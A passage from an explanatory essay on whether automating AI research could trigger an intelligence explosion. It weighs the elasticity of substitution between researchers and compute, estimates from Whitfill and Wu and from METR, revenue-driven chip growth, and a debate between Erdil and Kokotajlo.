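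For broad abilities to accelerate as well, algorithmic gains have to keep carrying over to them. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.2, which is enough for acceleration, but each 1 per cent gain in algorithms weakens their effect on broad abilities by 0.3 per cent, perhaps because good data on messier work is scarce. The total for broad abilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the 1 needed for acceleration. Progress in broad abilities therefore slows, even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

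Progress is uneven even within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each model closed on 45 research tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, at 29.7 per cent, but no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pretraining tasks. As in AI4AI-Bench, a perfect score is impossible on some tasks, so closing a small percentage of the gap can still be a useful advance.

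Outside the laboratories, the effects are harder to find. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This may reflect slow adoption as much as weak abilities. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark right or wrong. He finds that the length of task AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted. The Epoch index is also made up of benchmarks, so if its newest points come mainly from automatically marked tasks, each may add less to research than the calibration assumes.

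Narrow abilities could also lead to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is good only at optimising benchmark scores but discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating a model's weights during use. Models trained with that algorithm could learn messy jobs by doing them, without someone first collecting the data.

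## Can research speed up without more computing power?

An AI system that thought of such an algorithm would still have to test it. No theory reliably predicts how a change to a network's design or training data will affect the finished model, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. Both training runs use chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and the stock of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

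AI companies spend far more on trying things out than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) recount in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other preparation. The estimate is rough because it relies on documents that OpenAI shared with investors before the year was over, and on guesses about the size and length of training runs. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, where final runs accounted for 12.3 and 22.6 per cent of the spending respectively.

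### How well can labour replace experiments?

More researchers, human or artificial, can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing each experiment more carefully. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing per researcher. Researchers and computing replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but each is of little use without the other when σ is below 1.

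A standard formula gives research output *F* from experiment compute *K* and research labour *L*, here with equal weights:

*F* = (½*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. Suppose that *K* stays at 1 while *L* rises from 1 to 1,000. With σ = 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so output is 1/(½ + ½/1,000), or just under 2. The table gives the increase in output for this and other cases:

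| Elasticity | Labour doubles | Labour rises 10-fold | Labour rises 1,000-fold | Labour rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.40-fold | 2.9-fold | 17-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46-fold | 4.3-fold | 266-fold | No ceiling |

Doubling the workforce has almost the same effect in every row, so ordinary experience of hiring is little help in predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that research could speed up enormously before reaching it.

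Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the usual condition for explosive growth applies, and the return to research must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about a third, and multiplying by it would bring all their estimates of the return below 1. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

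These conditions describe long-run growth. If σ is 1 and labour's weight is a third, a thousandfold rise in labour would still make research ten times as fast at first, even if progress later faded.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of its headcount, wages, research compute and cost of renting chips. The companies used much more computing per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages, and the size of that response gives σ.

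Their first version of the calculation counts research compute in arithmetic operations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. Their second version counts how many experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its leading model. Models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

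There is reason to doubt both versions. If the first were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. The second depends on much weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. It put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. A ratio far from a third would not affect the estimates as long as it stayed constant, but they warn that if it shifted over the decade, the second estimate could be "badly wrong".

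Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried, which is true of the second version but not quite of the first. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first version's elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1. Companies also decide on staff and chips together, for reasons unrelated to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu advise caution, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

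### What sped up Anthropic?

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

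Compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them to use. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, the pace of research doubles, and labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the gain. After counting the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. He infers the growth in research compute from the company's incentives, so the true share could be higher. AI would also deserve some indirect credit, since it made the chips worth buying. But an acceleration that depended on extra chips is weaker evidence that AI could speed up research without them.

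METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would be a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### Getting more from each chip

The simplest way to save compute is to test ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the compute for one full-size test is enough for a thousand small ones. For example, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a study that used at most about $100,000 of chip time to compare training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did.

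But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving in computing power like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the number of experiments once, and then research runs into the same limit at a higher level. Small tests remove the limit only if AI keeps getting better at using them to predict the results of large experiments.

Choosing experiments better also helps. In the earlier calculation, a self-model raised the success rate from one in fifty to one in five, which reduced the average number of trials per improvement from fifty to five. This approach also has a limit. Even if every trial succeeded, the further reduction would be only fivefold, unless individual experiments also became more informative.

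More efficient code can speed up research only until chips run at their maximum speed. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining typically uses 15 to 35 per cent of that speed, and experiments probably use less, because chips sit idle between runs and while people fix errors. Perfect use of the chips would therefore make pretraining about three to seven times as fast, and would speed up experiments somewhat more.

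Better training algorithms are more promising because they have no known nearby limit. Forethought argues that such improvements have reduced the computing power each experiment needs and could keep doing so, allowing research to accelerate on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, a better algorithm makes both the leading model and the experiments more powerful, so if experiments have to keep pace with that model, a company can run no more of them than before.

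The dispute is therefore about whether tests must grow along with the models they are used to improve. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, which suggests that some tests must. But a company could still use small tests to discard most ideas and run large tests only on the rest. This helps less if many good ideas look bad at small scale, and nobody has measured how many do.

Some models of self-improvement don't address this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and explicitly excludes the conditions under which a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

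### When revenue buys more chips

In practice, the world's stock of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. AI can contribute to that growth because more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips to train even better models. This economic feedback loop can work within one company or across the whole economy.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this feedback loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research speeds up others. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent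 this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But the simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, the step that many sceptics doubt.

Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for acceleration when revenue buys compute and data, but they have not estimated it. Their other numbers allow a rough calculation. Their software feedback was 0.56, when it needed to be 1. Capability responds to training compute with a strength of 6.5, and compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research. Suppose that each extra point on the Epoch index lets a company spend 4.1 per cent more on chips. Leaving data aside, the total is then

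0.56 + 6.5 × 0.041 × (1 + 2/3) ≈ 1

The 1 in the brackets stands for chips that train models and the 2/3 for chips used in research. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a rise of 4.1 per cent per point compounds to slightly less than a doubling. Revenue at leading AI companies has recently tripled every year, so the requirement doesn't look demanding. If AI makes engineers only twice as productive, rather than four times, the requirement rises to about 7 per cent per point, or nearly a tripling overall.

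However, some of that revenue came from customers discovering what existing models could already do. The calculation also assumes that a company can buy any number of chips at the same price, and it shows only whether growth would speed up, not how soon.

Capital is the clearest limit on growth in computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. After three more triplings, OpenAI would be spending $1.35 trillion a year. Epoch says the whole industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, and thinks further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. Electric power may also run short, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

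The loop is also slow. A company can use a better algorithm on its existing chips immediately, but someone has to manufacture new chips, house them and supply them with power. If that took two years from the first payment, the loop could run only five times in a decade. Investors shorten the wait by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, which is how companies have financed most of their spending so far. This works only while investors expect that revenue.

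### Erdil and Kokotajlo

How soon AI might surpass people therefore depends on whether this slower loop limits progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question on 27 November to Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. Erdil said their main disagreement was about a software-only feedback loop, in which better AI uses a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data so much more efficiently that, for example, ten years of progress take six months.

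Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure. Patel's introduction gives his estimate as a chance of around 20 per cent that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, with 2040 as his median date for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, after which progress will probably accelerate a great deal.

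A low elasticity would block the step from automation to acceleration, since at 0.5 even unlimited labour only doubles research output. Kokotajlo acknowledged some uncertainty about this step. He also expects AI's other weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly once progress speeds up, but that can't help start the acceleration. Erdil's position is easier to defend on present evidence, because it requires only that the elasticity be unknown, not that it be low. Even so, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of ten years' progress in six months is large, and both men agreed that society needs a plan for it.

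Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He imagines that AI that excels at machine learning research could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. He argues that AI research suits automation because it has many checkable measures of success, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures make results easier to judge, but researchers still have to train a model before they can measure it.

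### A randomised experiment in a laboratory

Whitfill and Wu plan to replace historical data with randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute and measure how much progress each team makes. Using AI agents for the extra labour would be much cheaper than hiring people.

The company might divide its teams into four groups. One would work as usual, one would get ten times the labour, one ten times the compute, and one both. It could measure progress by the reduction in compute needed to train a model to a set standard. If labour and compute have equal weights, the group with extra labour should make 1.8 times the usual progress at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 3.2 times at 1 and 4.3 times at 2. Results from the group with extra compute would show whether the weights are equal. The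 group with both should make ten times the usual progress whatever the elasticity, so a smaller gain would show how much the teams duplicate one another's work.

An even easier substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help estimate the weights, but would be little help in estimating the elasticity. Doubling labour raises output 1.33-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and no manager's guess is precise enough to distinguish the two.

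To find out which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is right, the company would have to repeat the small-model trial with larger target models and see whether teams then needed larger experiments to make the same progress. Ho and Whitfill point out that at the largest sizes this takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.
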